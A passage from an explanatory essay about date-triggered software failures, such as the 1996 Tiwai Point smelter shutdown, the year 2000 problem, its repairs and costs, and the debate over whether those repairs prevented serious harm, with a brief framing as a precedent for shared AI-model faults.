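# Y2K, leap seconds and GPS rollovers as precedents for many systems failing at once

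## How one date can make many systems fail at once

A date-triggered failure occurs when a clock or calendar reaches a particular value. The best-known example is the year 2000 problem, in which programs that stored only the last two digits of a year could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Other failures have come from leap years, from the extra seconds that timekeepers occasionally add to world time, and from satellite-navigation counters that reach their limit and return to zero. Such faults can stop unconnected machines within the same hour, or even the same second, because every copy of a program contains the same defect and reads a clock. They are also a precedent for a newer worry about faults in the few AI models that a great many organisations share.

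### The smelter fault of 31 December 1996

The smelter at Tiwai Point, in the far south of New Zealand, makes aluminium by passing electric current through long rows of cells, and in 1996 computers regulated the temperature inside them. As 31 December began, the computers stopped. "Each of the 660 process control computers hung up simultaneously at midnight," the general manager, David Brewer, told the New Zealand Press Association, whose report *Happy Leap Day!* (Gergely, 2024) quotes at length. Staff ran the cells by hand through the night while they looked for the cause, and they restored normal production by mid-afternoon. By then five cells had overheated beyond repair, and replacing them cost more than NZ$1 million.

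1996 was a leap year, so 31 December was its 366th day. According to IndustryWeek's *The Real Year 2000 Nightmare*, the control program numbered the days of the year and did not accept 366 as a valid date. Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) reproduces a more specific account from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which worked under United Nations auspices. In that account, the program subtracted the number of days already counted from 366. In an ordinary year the result fell by one each day and reached 1 on 31 December. On the last day of a leap year it reached 0, and the program could handle only positive numbers.

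The same passage places the plant in Western Australia and a few lines later calls it "the New Zealand plant". New Zealand is right. Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* (1995), a catalogue he kept updating online until January 2000, names Tiwai Point, as do the Press Association and IndustryWeek. The time zones also rule out Western Australia. According to the Center, staff at a sister smelter in Tasmania heard of the shutdown in time to switch to manual control, but in summer midnight reaches Western Australia three hours after Tasmania, too late for a plant there to have warned them.

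What happened in Tasmania is less certain. The Press Association reported that the same problem struck the Bell Bay smelter two hours after Tiwai Point, because both plants ran a program written by staff of Comalco, the aluminium company. Neumann repeats this. The Center says that the warning and the manual override prevented the shutdown altogether. Both accounts could be partly true if the Bell Bay computers did hang two hours later but operators, having been warned, kept the cells at a safe temperature by hand. The accounts itemise damage only at Tiwai Point. The Press Association's report seems more reliable, because it appeared within days and quoted a named manager, while the Center wrote more than two years later and mixed up the country. The fault therefore probably struck both plants, and the warning may have limited the harm at Bell Bay.

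### Shared causes and chain reactions

The error in the day count was a latent fault, meaning a defect that has no effect until some condition, called the trigger, turns it into a failure. Here the trigger was the arrival of day 366. The failure of a single controller would have been a nuisance, but the damage at Tiwai Point occurred because 660 controllers had the same fault and the same trigger.

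Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several components fail. The main danger is that a backup can fail together with the system it protects. Bearne (2009) describes an in-house control system at Bell Bay with one computer for each cell and a supervisory computer for every sixteen cells. Tiwai Point had 660 machines, which suggests a similar layout. This design copes well with broken hardware, because operators have to run only one cell by hand if its computer fails, but it gives no protection against an error in the program that all the computers run. In 1999 the Y2K Cooperation Center warned of the same problem in programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. It said that a standby controller is usually similar in design to the main one, so the same date will stop both.

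A common-cause failure is a synchronized failure when the systems are operated separately and fail at or near the same moment. The Tiwai Point and Bell Bay smelters are on opposite sides of the Tasman Sea, each with its own staff and potlines. No signal had to pass between them for both to fail.

In a cascade, by contrast, one system's failure causes the next. Neumann lists an Irish telephone outage in which an upgrade failed, the backup failed too, and the trouble spread through Dublin. He also lists a clock error at SRI, the Californian research institute where he worked. After a crash, a computer there reset its clock to the average of eleven other computers' clocks. One of these, at the University of Maryland, was wrong by 12 years, which left the SRI clock wrong by 15 months. Operators can stop a cascade by cutting the connection along which it spreads, or by discarding a wildly wrong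 input, as later clock algorithms do. Cutting every line between Tiwai Point and Bell Bay would only have delayed the warning.

One event can include both common-cause and cascading failures. At Tiwai Point, a single cause stopped the controllers at the same time, and the five cells then overheated without them.

### What a backup is worth

Reliability engineers put a number on shared causes with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for studies of nuclear reactor safety. Suppose that a plant has two redundant units, either of which can do the job alone, and that each fails with probability Q. Let β be the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a cause common to both units. Each unit then fails for reasons of its own with probability (1−β)Q, and both do so by coincidence with probability ((1−β)Q)². The common cause disables the pair with probability βQ. Adding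 the two routes gives, to a close approximation:

P(both fail) ≈ ((1−β)Q)² + βQ

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the coincidence term is 0.00000081 and the common-cause term is 0.0001, so the pair fails about once in 10,000 occasions. If the units were independent, it would fail once in 1,000,000 (Q²). A shared cause behind only one failure in ten makes the pair about a hundred times more likely to fail, and the common-cause term accounts for nearly all of that risk. A third identical unit would shrink the coincidence term to less than one in a billion, but the total would stay at about one in 10,000.

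The model works less well for date faults. Engineers estimate β largely from records of past failures, which do not include a latent fault whose date has not yet come. An analyst who studied the Tiwai Point controllers in mid-December 1996 could reasonably have concluded that they broke down one at a time, even though β was 1 for the date fault that mattered. A single value of Q does not describe such a fault either, because the chance of failure is almost zero every day until the trigger date, when it rises to nearly 1.

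### Separate authors, shared mistakes

If identical copies of a program fail together, an obvious remedy is to have different people write separate versions. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write software to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote among the results. The strongest claims for the method depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

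Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification for a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Working separately, the students wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

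Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

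Part of the explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers go wrong in the same hard places. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had worked out the mathematics in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. For a random input, two such programs both fail with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average over inputs and Var for the variance. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

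The last day of a leap year is a hard input in this sense, and so is 29 February. Neumann reports that on that date in 1992 a mail program crashed systems worldwide, a car park in San Diego issued a ticket for 30 February, and a tape program from Prime Computer failed, probably because it added one to the year and got 29 February 1993, which does not exist. Gergely records that on 29 February 2024 card payments stopped at a Swedish supermarket chain and at petrol stations across New Zealand, several Japanese police departments could not issue driving licences, and a rally game only a few months old crashed. Nothing suggests that one team wrote all of these systems. Programs written separately can also share faulty code. Two of the programs that locked up in 1992, a mail system and a newsreader, came from different authors who had both used version 2.0 of Borland's C++ compiler, and the fault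 appears to have been in a date routine that Borland supplied with it.

Knight and Leveson's experiment drew sharp criticism, especially from Algirdas Avižienis and others who had developed N-version programming. The critics objected that the programmers were students, that 200 test cases made a weak acceptance test, and that a properly disciplined project would have removed many of the shared errors. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that some of the students had years of industrial experience, and that the experiment tested only the claim that versions fail statistically independently. They had not concluded that multiple versions are useless, and on average a vote among three of their programs failed far less often than a single program. The objections give some reason to doubt the size of the effect, since one small problem and 27 programmers cannot establish a value for industry at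 large. They give much less reason to assume independence. A better process might leave fewer shared errors, but multiplying the failure probabilities together would be safe only if the process also made every input equally hard.

### Why the timing of failures matters

When systems fail together, having to repair them all at once adds to the problem. Suppose a fleet (all the deployed copies of one piece of software or device, whoever operates them) has 10,000 systems, and 500 of them fail in a year. Each repair takes one engineer two days, and 50 engineers are available.

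Suppose 500 systems fail, each takes one engineer two days to repair, and 50 engineers are available. The repairs take 1,000 person-days in total, whenever the failures happen. If the failures are spread evenly over 250 working days, two systems fail each day and need four person-days of work, which is 8% of the engineers' daily capacity. Each system is working again in two days. If all 500 fail on the same morning, the engineers can restore only 50 every two days, so the last owner waits 20 days and the average wait is 11 days. Total downtime rises from 1,000 system-days to 5,500.

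This calculation assumes that an engineer must attend to each machine. Software faults sometimes take less work to fix, because once one team has found the cause, other sites may only need to copy the correction. On 1 November 1992 the clocks of Tandem's CLX computers failed at 3 p.m. local time. The fault first affected New Zealand, where it disrupted the cash machines and shop payment terminals of the bank Westpac. According to Neumann, similar problems appeared in one time zone after another over the next four hours, until engineers had identified an error in the microcode (the lowest layer of the processor's instructions) and had a fix ready, before it was 3 p.m. in Europe. Some sites in later time zones avoided the failure by moving their clocks past 3 p.m. and others by setting theirs back two years, and it helped that the day was a Sunday.

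Such a rescue works only if the warning arrives before the failure. On leap day 1992, the developer of the mail system that hung because of Borland's date routine tried to warn his users by mail. Many of them did not see the message until Sunday or Monday, when their computers had already frozen.

### What decides the damage

The harm from a date-triggered fault depends on the answers to five questions.

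Product names are a poor guide to which systems share a fault, because the defect may be in a component that many suppliers use, as the Borland case shows.

Systems with the same date fault can fail hours apart if they follow local time. In 1989 an operating system called MTS crashed at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne when its count of days since 1 March 1900 reached 32,768, one more than a signed 16-bit number can hold. In a rollover like this, a counter passes its largest value and returns to its smallest. Installations on the east coast of the United States crashed five hours later because the count followed local dates. If it had followed universal time, the systems in both places would have crashed at the same instant.

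If owners know that a particular date will trigger a fault, they can attempt remediation, which means finding and repairing the fault before that date. Otherwise they are left with fix on failure, the policy of repairing a system only after it has failed. Everyone at Comalco could see that 1996 had 366 days, but to attempt remediation they also needed to know that the extra day would trigger a fault.

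Operators could probably have found the smelter fault beforehand by setting a spare controller's clock to 31 December of a leap year, but only if someone had thought to test that date.

Whether recovery is fast enough depends on how long the process can run without its computers. The staff at Tiwai Point had theirs working again in well under a day, but that was too slow for five of the cells.

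## The year 2000 fault, its repair and the failures that occurred

The year 2000 fault came from a way of writing dates that programmers everywhere had used for decades, so it turned up in payrolls, shop tills, hospital laboratories and anti-aircraft missiles. The smelter fault, by contrast, was in a program that one company had written for its own plants.

Programmers adopted the two-digit year to save money. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (February 1999) that memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers left out the century, expecting owners to replace the machines and programs before the omission mattered. Many records were on punched cards that held 80 characters, and dropping "19" saved two characters per date. Thomas quotes Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal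 Reserve, who had written such programs and said in 1998 that he had never expected them to last more than a few years. Many did last, and newer programs kept the format partly so that they could work with the old data.

### How two digits produce a wrong answer

A payroll program can work out an employee's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1965, a two-digit program gave the right answer in 1999:

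99 − 65 = 34

A year later it gave

00 − 65 = −65

where 35 was meant. The error always has the same size. If one date falls before 2000 and the other after it, the subtraction comes out exactly 100 too low (35 − 100 = −65). If both dates fall on the same side, it comes out right.

A program that checks for impossible ages rejects −65 and either stops or prints an error message. A program with no room for a minus sign stores the age as 65, so it treats a 35-year-old as old enough for a pension. A clerk is less likely to notice this second error, because 65 is a plausible age. The payroll software at Berlin's German Opera probably made a similar error in January 2000, since Thomas reports that it treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and refused the parents a family subsidy.

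The same arithmetic had already gone wrong for very old people. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds. She was 104, but her birth year was recorded as "88", and subtracting 88 from 92 gave an age of 4.

Programs also compare dates to see which is later, and a two-digit year of 00 counts as earlier than 99. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept repeating the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because its software treated a bulletin stamped 99 as newer than one stamped 00. Expiry checks make the same comparison, so in 1997 a card terminal could reject a card valid until "00" as 97 years out of date. Thomas also repeats a story that Marks and Spencer, the British retailer, turned away tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900.

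### Clocks, leap years and special codes

Personal computers had a further problem in their hardware. From the mid-1980s, a battery-powered chip kept the date while the machine was off, but it advanced only the last two digits of the year. The century was stored in a separate memory location, normally set to 19. When 99 became 00, some machines corrected the century, while others left it at 19 and gave the year as 1900.

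Microsoft's DOS operating system accepted only dates from 1980 to 2099, so a PC that gave it the year 1900 fell back to a default date in 1980. That date was probably 4 January, which an energy-management computer in a Chicago federal building showed after the rollover. Thomas gives it as 1 April, and may have misread the American form 1-4-1980. New files on such a machine were dated twenty years too early, so they could go unnoticed at the front of a list sorted by date. Many of these PCs could be fixed by setting the date once by hand. Machines with one version of the Award start-up software were harder to fix, because that version accepted only the years 1994 to 1999 and no other program could override it. Their owners had to replace the start-up software or the whole PC.

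Factories ran equipment with rack-mounted PCs and programmable logic controllers, and most of the controllers also stored two-digit years. Some devices attached to a controller kept their own clocks, so a sensor could still send the wrong year after an engineer had corrected the controller. The control programs often had no documentation.

Other programmers left 29 February out of 2000 because they misremembered the leap-year rule. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. These programmers knew the exception for years divisible by 100 but had forgotten that years divisible by 400 are still leap years. Programmers who knew only that leap years are divisible by 4 got 2000 right by luck.

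Some programs used a year as a code. A file might end with a dummy record dated 99, which sorted last and marked where the program should stop reading. Such a program could stop early at a genuine record from 1999. Other programs might use 00 to mark records to ignore, and these could skip everything from 2000.

### Finding and changing the code

In January 1997 the British standards body BSI published four rules for a system that could cope with the year 2000. The current date should never interrupt the system's operation, and its date functions should behave the same before, during and after 2000. The century in every stored or exchanged date had to be clear, either written out or worked out by an unambiguous rule. The system also had to treat 2000 as a leap year.

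Repair projects began with an inventory, which was often harder than expected. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. The US Department of Defense did not know how many mission-critical systems it had. Thomas, who led year 2000 services at the consultancy Deloitte for several years, once addressed 60 computing directors from one large British group and found that none was confident they could rebuild the group's key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had kept undocumented corrected versions in their own directories and had since left.

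Teams then assessed their systems by scanning programs for date fields, testing equipment and deciding what to repair first. Some priorities were surprising. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. Programmers then changed the code and data, and tested each program alone and then with the systems it exchanged data with. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that a lead agency for the most important federal services ensure that these tests ran end to end, across organisational boundaries, and that someone independent checked them.

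After testing, staff put the repaired version into service. They also planned for any faults they had missed, with measures such as manual procedures and extra staff on the night of the rollover.

Many organisations started late. The Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Year 2000 Problem* (1997) analysed questionnaires from 74 government agencies. Only 36% had a corporate plan for managing risk, and few had tested their systems comprehensively or prepared for failures. Most had left the matter to their computing departments, which had less reason to ask whether a supplier of electricity or water would be ready. Two years later, preparations were further along, at least in the United States. *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (Dorobek, 1999) reported that federal agencies had finished repairs on 99% of their mission-critical systems. That figure excluded less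 important systems, and organisations had postponed some of those repairs until after 1 January 2000.

### Expansion, windowing and replacement

Programmers had three main ways to deal with a two-digit year. In date expansion, they rewrote every year with four digits, so the payroll program calculated 2000 − 1965 = 35. In windowing, they left the stored data alone and added a rule for guessing the century. With a cut-off at 20, for example, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999, so it also calculates 2000 − 1965 = 35. The third option was to replace the system.

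| Method | Cost | Main risk | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | High, because programs, files and connected systems all change | A connected system still uses the old format | Lasts until the year 9999 |
| Windowing | Lower, because only the code changes | Programmers miss a place, or connected systems use different cut-offs | Fails when dates reach the cut-off |
| Replacement | Often high, especially if the owner adds new features | The project runs late and loses its testing time | Lasts if the new system handles dates properly |

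Different cut-offs could corrupt data even when both sides had repaired their programs. If a lender with a cut-off at 20 receives a loan record from a partner with a cut-off at 50, the lender's program interprets the repayment year "35" as 1935 instead of 2035. Companies along a supply chain therefore had to agree on one window. Some programmers used a sliding window, which covers a fixed number of years on each side of the current date and moves forward with it.

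Suppliers and consultants often recommended replacement, which earned them more profit. Computing projects commonly run late, and because this deadline could not move, managers cut short the testing of replacement systems. According to Thomas, some of the resulting failures came later and were rarely identified publicly as year 2000 problems.

The cheapest fix was to turn the clock back. Setting the year to 1972 instead of 2000 keeps the days of the week and the leap day correct, because the calendar in this period repeats every 28 years. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), describes most fixes outside the United States as temporary clock rollbacks that owners would eventually have to correct.

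### A window that closed in 2020

Windowing could lead to a later failure. For example, a billing program with the cut-off at 20 reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It works for twenty years after the start of 2000, but on 1 January 2020 it reads 20 as 1920.

In January 2020 some utility companies sent bills dated 1920, as this rule predicts. In the same month, parking meters in New York City refused credit cards, tills made by Novitus had trouble with the date, and the wrestling game *WWE 2K20* crashed until its publisher issued a patch. These failures are weaker evidence. An expired setting in the card software could also have caused the parking meter fault, and a game released in 2019 could contain a repair from the 1990s only if its developers reused old code.

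Engineers had foreseen that systems would fail as their windows closed. The Senate committee warned of it in February 2000, and Thomas observed in 2017 that nobody knew how many systems would be affected. Those who chose windowing had generally expected someone to replace the programs first, as programmers had in the 1960s. Because cut-offs varied, windowing had the advantage of splitting one shared trigger date into several. Some PCs, for example, used 80, which postpones the problem to 2080. However, a popular cut-off such as 20 could still make many systems fail together.

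### What made organisations act

Technical staff knew about the fault long before their managers did. A survey of 535 British organisations in May 1995 found that 70% of computing managers were fully aware of it, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

Auditors did much to change this. By 1997 most British audit firms had told their clients that they would need certificates for all business-critical systems before the auditors could approve the accounts on the assumption that the business would continue. This forced directors who had ignored their programmers to act. The demand for certificates also spread from company to company, since each needed assurances from its suppliers. Thomas describes suppliers that exploited this demand by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy a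 newer model.

Around one card terminal in ten could not accept cards that expired in 2000. Visa, the card network, first asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards, then announced monthly fines for banks whose systems still failed. Thomas puts the maximum fine at £10,000 a month, but the newspaper report he quotes gives a range of £600 to £100,000, depending on the volume of business. Visa estimated that 1.3 million outlets worldwide still had the fault.

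The US Securities and Exchange Commission reminded public companies and investment firms that the laws against fraud covered what they told investors about the year 2000 fault. It also took action against brokers who failed to report their readiness.

Fear of lawsuits discouraged companies from sharing information about year 2000 problems. A company that told others about a faulty product, or assured them that a product was safe, could be sued if it turned out to be wrong. Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 19 October 1998, which limited the liability of companies that made such statements in good faith. The Act also eased some of the antitrust concerns that deterred competitors from sharing test results. A second law, in July 1999, aimed to discourage frivolous suits and encourage companies to settle year 2000 problems out of court.

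According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, President Clinton created a Year 2000 Conversion Council in February 1998 to coordinate the government's work, and Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds for federal systems. John Koskinen, who chaired the Council, set up more than 20 working groups, each pairing a federal agency with an industry's trade associations. The Senate committee said the Council relied on cooperation because there was too little time to write new regulations, except in industries such as finance where regulators already had the powers they needed.

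Other governments followed at different speeds. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen later said that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries came to the next meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had started a serious national programme. Between the two meetings, the United Nations and the World Bank helped set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which had no power to compel anyone to act. It organised regional conferences and sent bulletins about every ten days to more than 400 correspondents, so that a country starting late could learn which equipment others had already tested.

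### What the repairs cost

Nobody knows how much the world spent. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American government and business together spent about $100 billion. The research firm Gartner put the US figure at $150 billion to $225 billion, and its competitor IDC put it at $134 billion, out of $320 billion worldwide. A *Newsweek* journalist estimated the global total at $500 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) estimated in its final report that private organisations had spent $200 billion worldwide. *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000) gave £20 billion for Britain without citing a source.

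These figures have a weak basis. Organisations had no agreed method, and many multiplied their lines of code by a price per line, often one dollar. In Australia, fewer than half of the agencies that auditors surveyed in 1997 could estimate their total. It was also hard to decide what to count. A company that replaced an old system in 1998 might have replaced it in 2001 anyway, and the Department of Commerce noted that some of the spending had only paid for such replacements earlier than planned. The US federal total of about $8.3 billion is probably more reliable, because the Office of Management and Budget was already tracking the agencies' progress.

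Critics of the British programme contrasted it with Italy, whose government had supposedly spent only £1.6 million. According to Goodwin, Gartner said this sum covered the running costs of Italy's coordination office and left out billions spent by departments and businesses.

In 1996 programmers expected to charge $1 to $2 to repair each line of code on a business mainframe, and forecasters thought that a shortage of skilled staff would raise this to more than $4 by 1998. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that the price fell to a few cents as automatic tools became good at finding and correcting dates. Repairing a program of 500,000 lines would cost $500,000 to $1 million at the 1996 price, but $25,000 at five cents a line. An estimate based on a dollar a line could therefore greatly overstate the cost of late repairs, although the price per line excluded some work, such as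 replacing a controller on an oil platform.

Organisations that started late benefited because the early starters had already paid to develop the tools and found where the dangerous faults were. Nobody could have known in 1996 that waiting would be so much cheaper. If every organisation had waited, no early customers would have paid for the tools.

### Tests with the clock set forward

The most direct way to find a date fault is to set a system's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watch what happens. In mid-1997 the car manufacturer Chrysler did this for a whole factory, shutting its assembly plant at Sterling Heights, Michigan, and changing the clocks. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out. The time clocks also failed, so the company could not have calculated its workers' pay. An inventory limited to production machinery would have left out both systems.

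Thomas reports that in mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing to happen. The computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Thomas took the story from a website that collected such accounts, and he names neither the utility nor the plant, so the case is less certain than Chrysler's, which the company's chairman described. If the story is accurate, the reactor failed safely. The clock test of the Millennium Dome in London produced errors so fast that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them.

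The food company Kraft offers better numbers. It tested 832 programmable logic controllers and found that 83 of them, about 10%, used dates. Three of those, or 4%, had a fault that would have affected them in 2000. They made up about 0.4% of the total. Kraft still had to look at all 832. It treated every one as critical, because it would have to destroy any food that a controller might have cooked wrongly.

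Kraft's result helps explain why forecasts for embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, varied so much. A British government campaign wrote in early 1998 that about 5% of embedded systems failed compliance tests, as did 50% to 80% of sophisticated ones. The Senate committee reported that forecasters had expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, until tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The early forecasts were clearly too high, although these rates do not measure quite the same thing. A machine can fail a compliance test by printing the wrong year while continuing to run, and a count of all chips includes the great majority that never use a date.

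Testing could also cause failures. In February 1999 a technician at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania meant to change the date on a test computer, but changed it on one that was monitoring the plant and still had the year 2000 fault. The plant's computers crashed, and workers had to monitor the plant with older manual equipment for about seven hours. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system broke down during tests three days before 1 January 2000.

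### Failures before the date

The year 2000 fault could affect a program as soon as it handled a date in that year, which might be long before midnight on 31 December 1999. Insurers and card companies therefore had problems early. One insurer sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900.

Some Racal card terminals, which HSBC had supplied to British shops, failed four days before the new year because they looked four working days ahead when they processed a payment. On Monday 27 December 1999, that date was still Friday the 31st. On Tuesday it was Monday 3 January 2000, which the terminals read as a date in 1900, and around 10,000 of them began rejecting cards. Shops used paper slips instead and claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. The terminals recovered by themselves on 1 January, when the current date and the date ahead were both in 2000 and could be compared correctly again.

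A failure in 1996 affected only the organisations whose programs used dates furthest in the future, and it gave the others time to search for the same fault. The smelter had no such early warning, because its program counted days within a single year and could not reach day 366 until that day arrived.

### The night of 1 January 2000

The United States ran a temporary centre, with about 175 to 200 staff, to collect reports from government and industry during the rollover. Each sector began as "green", and a significant failure would have changed it to "yellow" or "red". The Senate committee counted hundreds of computer problems in the weeks that followed, most of them quickly corrected, and concluded that none had caused serious disruption. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reached the same conclusion for the whole world.

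Both bodies depended on what others told them, and companies and governments had little reason to report their own failures. The Senate committee could not verify each incident on its list, or be sure that the year 2000 fault had caused it. It noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents on the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had found many there. In the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, attributes some of the underreporting abroad to embarrassment. The official count is therefore too low. The missing cases are probably small, though, since a country could hardly hide a national power cut or a banking collapse.

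Many of the known failures only displayed a wrong date. France's weather service published a map for "01/01/19100". Some programming languages give the year as the number of years since 1900, and careless programmers had put "19" in front of it, which worked until 99 became 100. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, or $2.50 a day for 36,500 days, for a film that its computer calculated was a century overdue.

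More serious faults interrupted services for hours or days. A bank's transfer system delayed $50 million in payments from Medicare, the US health programme for older people, by one day. Systems that warn of dangerous wind changes near runways stopped with an error message at eight American sites, and technicians restarted all of them within about two hours. Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch computers failed, and staff worked by hand until 19 January. At British airfields, the equipment that measures visibility along runways shut down at 4 a.m. because its date did not match a master computer's, but the weather was clear and nobody was flying.

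In several cases a repair already existed and the owner had not installed it. Merchants who had ignored a free update to their payment software charged card customers repeatedly for the same purchase. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to its accounts for the same reason. One correction could protect every copy of a program, but only if thousands of separate owners each installed it.

### The reported reactor shutdowns

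The most alarming claim about the rollover, that it disrupted nuclear power stations, has little support. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the figure comes from a news page that its publisher has since removed. Two weeks after the rollover, Goodwin wrote that safety systems had failed at ten nuclear power stations at the same time.

The Senate committee recorded only small faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants, and staff quickly corrected them. Its foreign examples include problems at one nuclear plant, also unrelated to safety. The International Y2K Cooperation Center had forecast no nuclear safety incidents and afterwards listed this among its correct predictions. In Japan, radiation-monitoring equipment at the Shika plant failed seconds after midnight, but officials found no excess radiation.

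If fifteen large reactors had shut down on one night, the grid would also have lost about 15 gigawatts of supply, which its operators could not have missed. Early reports of computer faults at about 15 plants may have been retold as reports of shutdowns. This is a guess without the original page, but the official accounts give good reason to reject the shutdown claim.

### Failures caused by the repairs

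Changing millions of lines of code in a hurry was bound to introduce new faults. The best-known case affected American intelligence satellites. At midnight Greenwich time, 7 p.m. in Washington, a patch meant to prevent year 2000 failures disabled a ground station at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. The station's computers stopped processing the data from five satellites, although the satellites themselves were working.

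Thomas says that the station processed nothing for two and a half hours, while other accounts say nearly three. Staff then switched to a backup procedure that produced only a small amount of data. Thomas says this lasted several days, but other accounts say the station fully recovered late on 2 January. The Senate committee's list mentions the outage without saying that a repair had caused it, so a reader could easily conclude that the system failed because nobody had fixed it.

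Civilian organisations had similar trouble. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to fix the year 2000 fault put wrong data on water and refuse bills, and 20,000 households received correct ones a month late. The telephone company Ameritech had to reprint the government pages of Milwaukee's directory because software it had updated for the year 2000 had filled them with errors. An Australian utility that installed a replacement system could no longer issue accurate bills or monitor its finances. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

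### The PathLAN screening error

The worst documented harm to patients came from PathLAN, a laboratory system that nine English hospitals used in screening pregnant women for Down's syndrome. The chance of the condition rises with the mother's age, so the program combined her age with her blood test results to estimate her risk. It had worked correctly for ten years, but from January 2000 it kept running while calculating the women's ages wrongly.

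Nothing crashed, and the laboratory continued to issue results that looked normal, but more than 150 women received wrong ones. High-risk women who should have been offered a further test were told they did not need one. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and the error also led to two abortions.

Staff did not find and correct the fault until 24 May. Thomas credits a health visitor in Yorkshire, who noticed that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition. However, women usually had this test about four months into pregnancy, so the first births after a wrong result would have come around the end of May. The health visitor may therefore have noticed affected pregnancies as well as births.

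The PathLAN error was not immediately obvious, unlike a controller that stops at midnight, which engineers can start work on at once. Nobody looked for the error until someone noticed a pattern across many patients, and none of the monitoring on the night could have detected it. Errors like this make a count of failures in the first week of January a poor measure of the total harm.

### Later in 2000 and after

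Gartner expected problems to peak in mid-2000 and linger until 2003, as companies ran their first quarterly and annual accounts after the date change. The Senate committee's forecast of only minor nuisances was closer to what happened.

The leap day on 29 February caused a second, smaller group of failures. Montreal's tax system read the date as 1 March 1900 and miscalculated interest on late payments. At Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, staff kept aircraft maintenance records on paper for the day. About 4,000 payment terminals in New Zealand could not authenticate transactions properly.

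The last trigger of the year was day 366, which had also stopped the smelters in 1996. On that day, 31 December 2000, the on-board computers of 29 new trains in Norway rejected the date and the trains would not start. Engineers got them moving by setting the clocks back a month, which gave the railway a month to find a proper repair.

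## Whether the year 2000 repairs prevented serious harm

Most computers kept working on 1 January 2000, and people have argued about the reason ever since. They often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that the fault was real, that unrepaired systems would have caused serious harm, and that the repairs were worth the money.

The PathLAN screening errors and the Racal card terminals show that the year 2000 fault was real, and the serious critics accept this. They dispute how much harm it could do and whether all the spending was necessary. A real fault might only print the wrong year on a bus ticket, and a bank that needed to repair its payment software may still have wasted money replacing equipment that had nothing wrong with it.

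The quiet night itself settles very little. If the fault was dangerous and the repairs worked, repaired systems would have run normally. If the fault was harmless, they would have run normally too:

P(quiet | dangerous fault, repaired) ≈ P(quiet | harmless fault, repaired)

The small number of serious failures at the start of 2000 is about equally likely whether the repairs worked or the danger was small to begin with, so it gives little reason to prefer either explanation. Systems that owners repaired late, only slightly or not at all provide better evidence.

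### Quiggin's argument

The Australian economist John Quiggin makes the fullest sceptical case in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems, but argues that organisations wasted most of the money they spent specifically on the year 2000 fault. He also argues that by early 1999 they had enough evidence to choose to repair systems only when they failed.

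Quiggin begins by noting that organisations have always had to cope with software errors. Where they cannot tolerate a failure, engineers add independent controls or use equipment that fails safely, such as a level-crossing gate that closes when it loses power. He argues that date calculations are so error-prone that a competent designer would not let anything vital depend on them. He adds that every leap year since the early 1960s must have produced wrong dates, and he takes the lack of publicity as a sign that they did little harm. This overstates the case, because the Tiwai Point smelter shut down on the last day of a leap year and the New Zealand press reported it. However, the damage stayed within one company.

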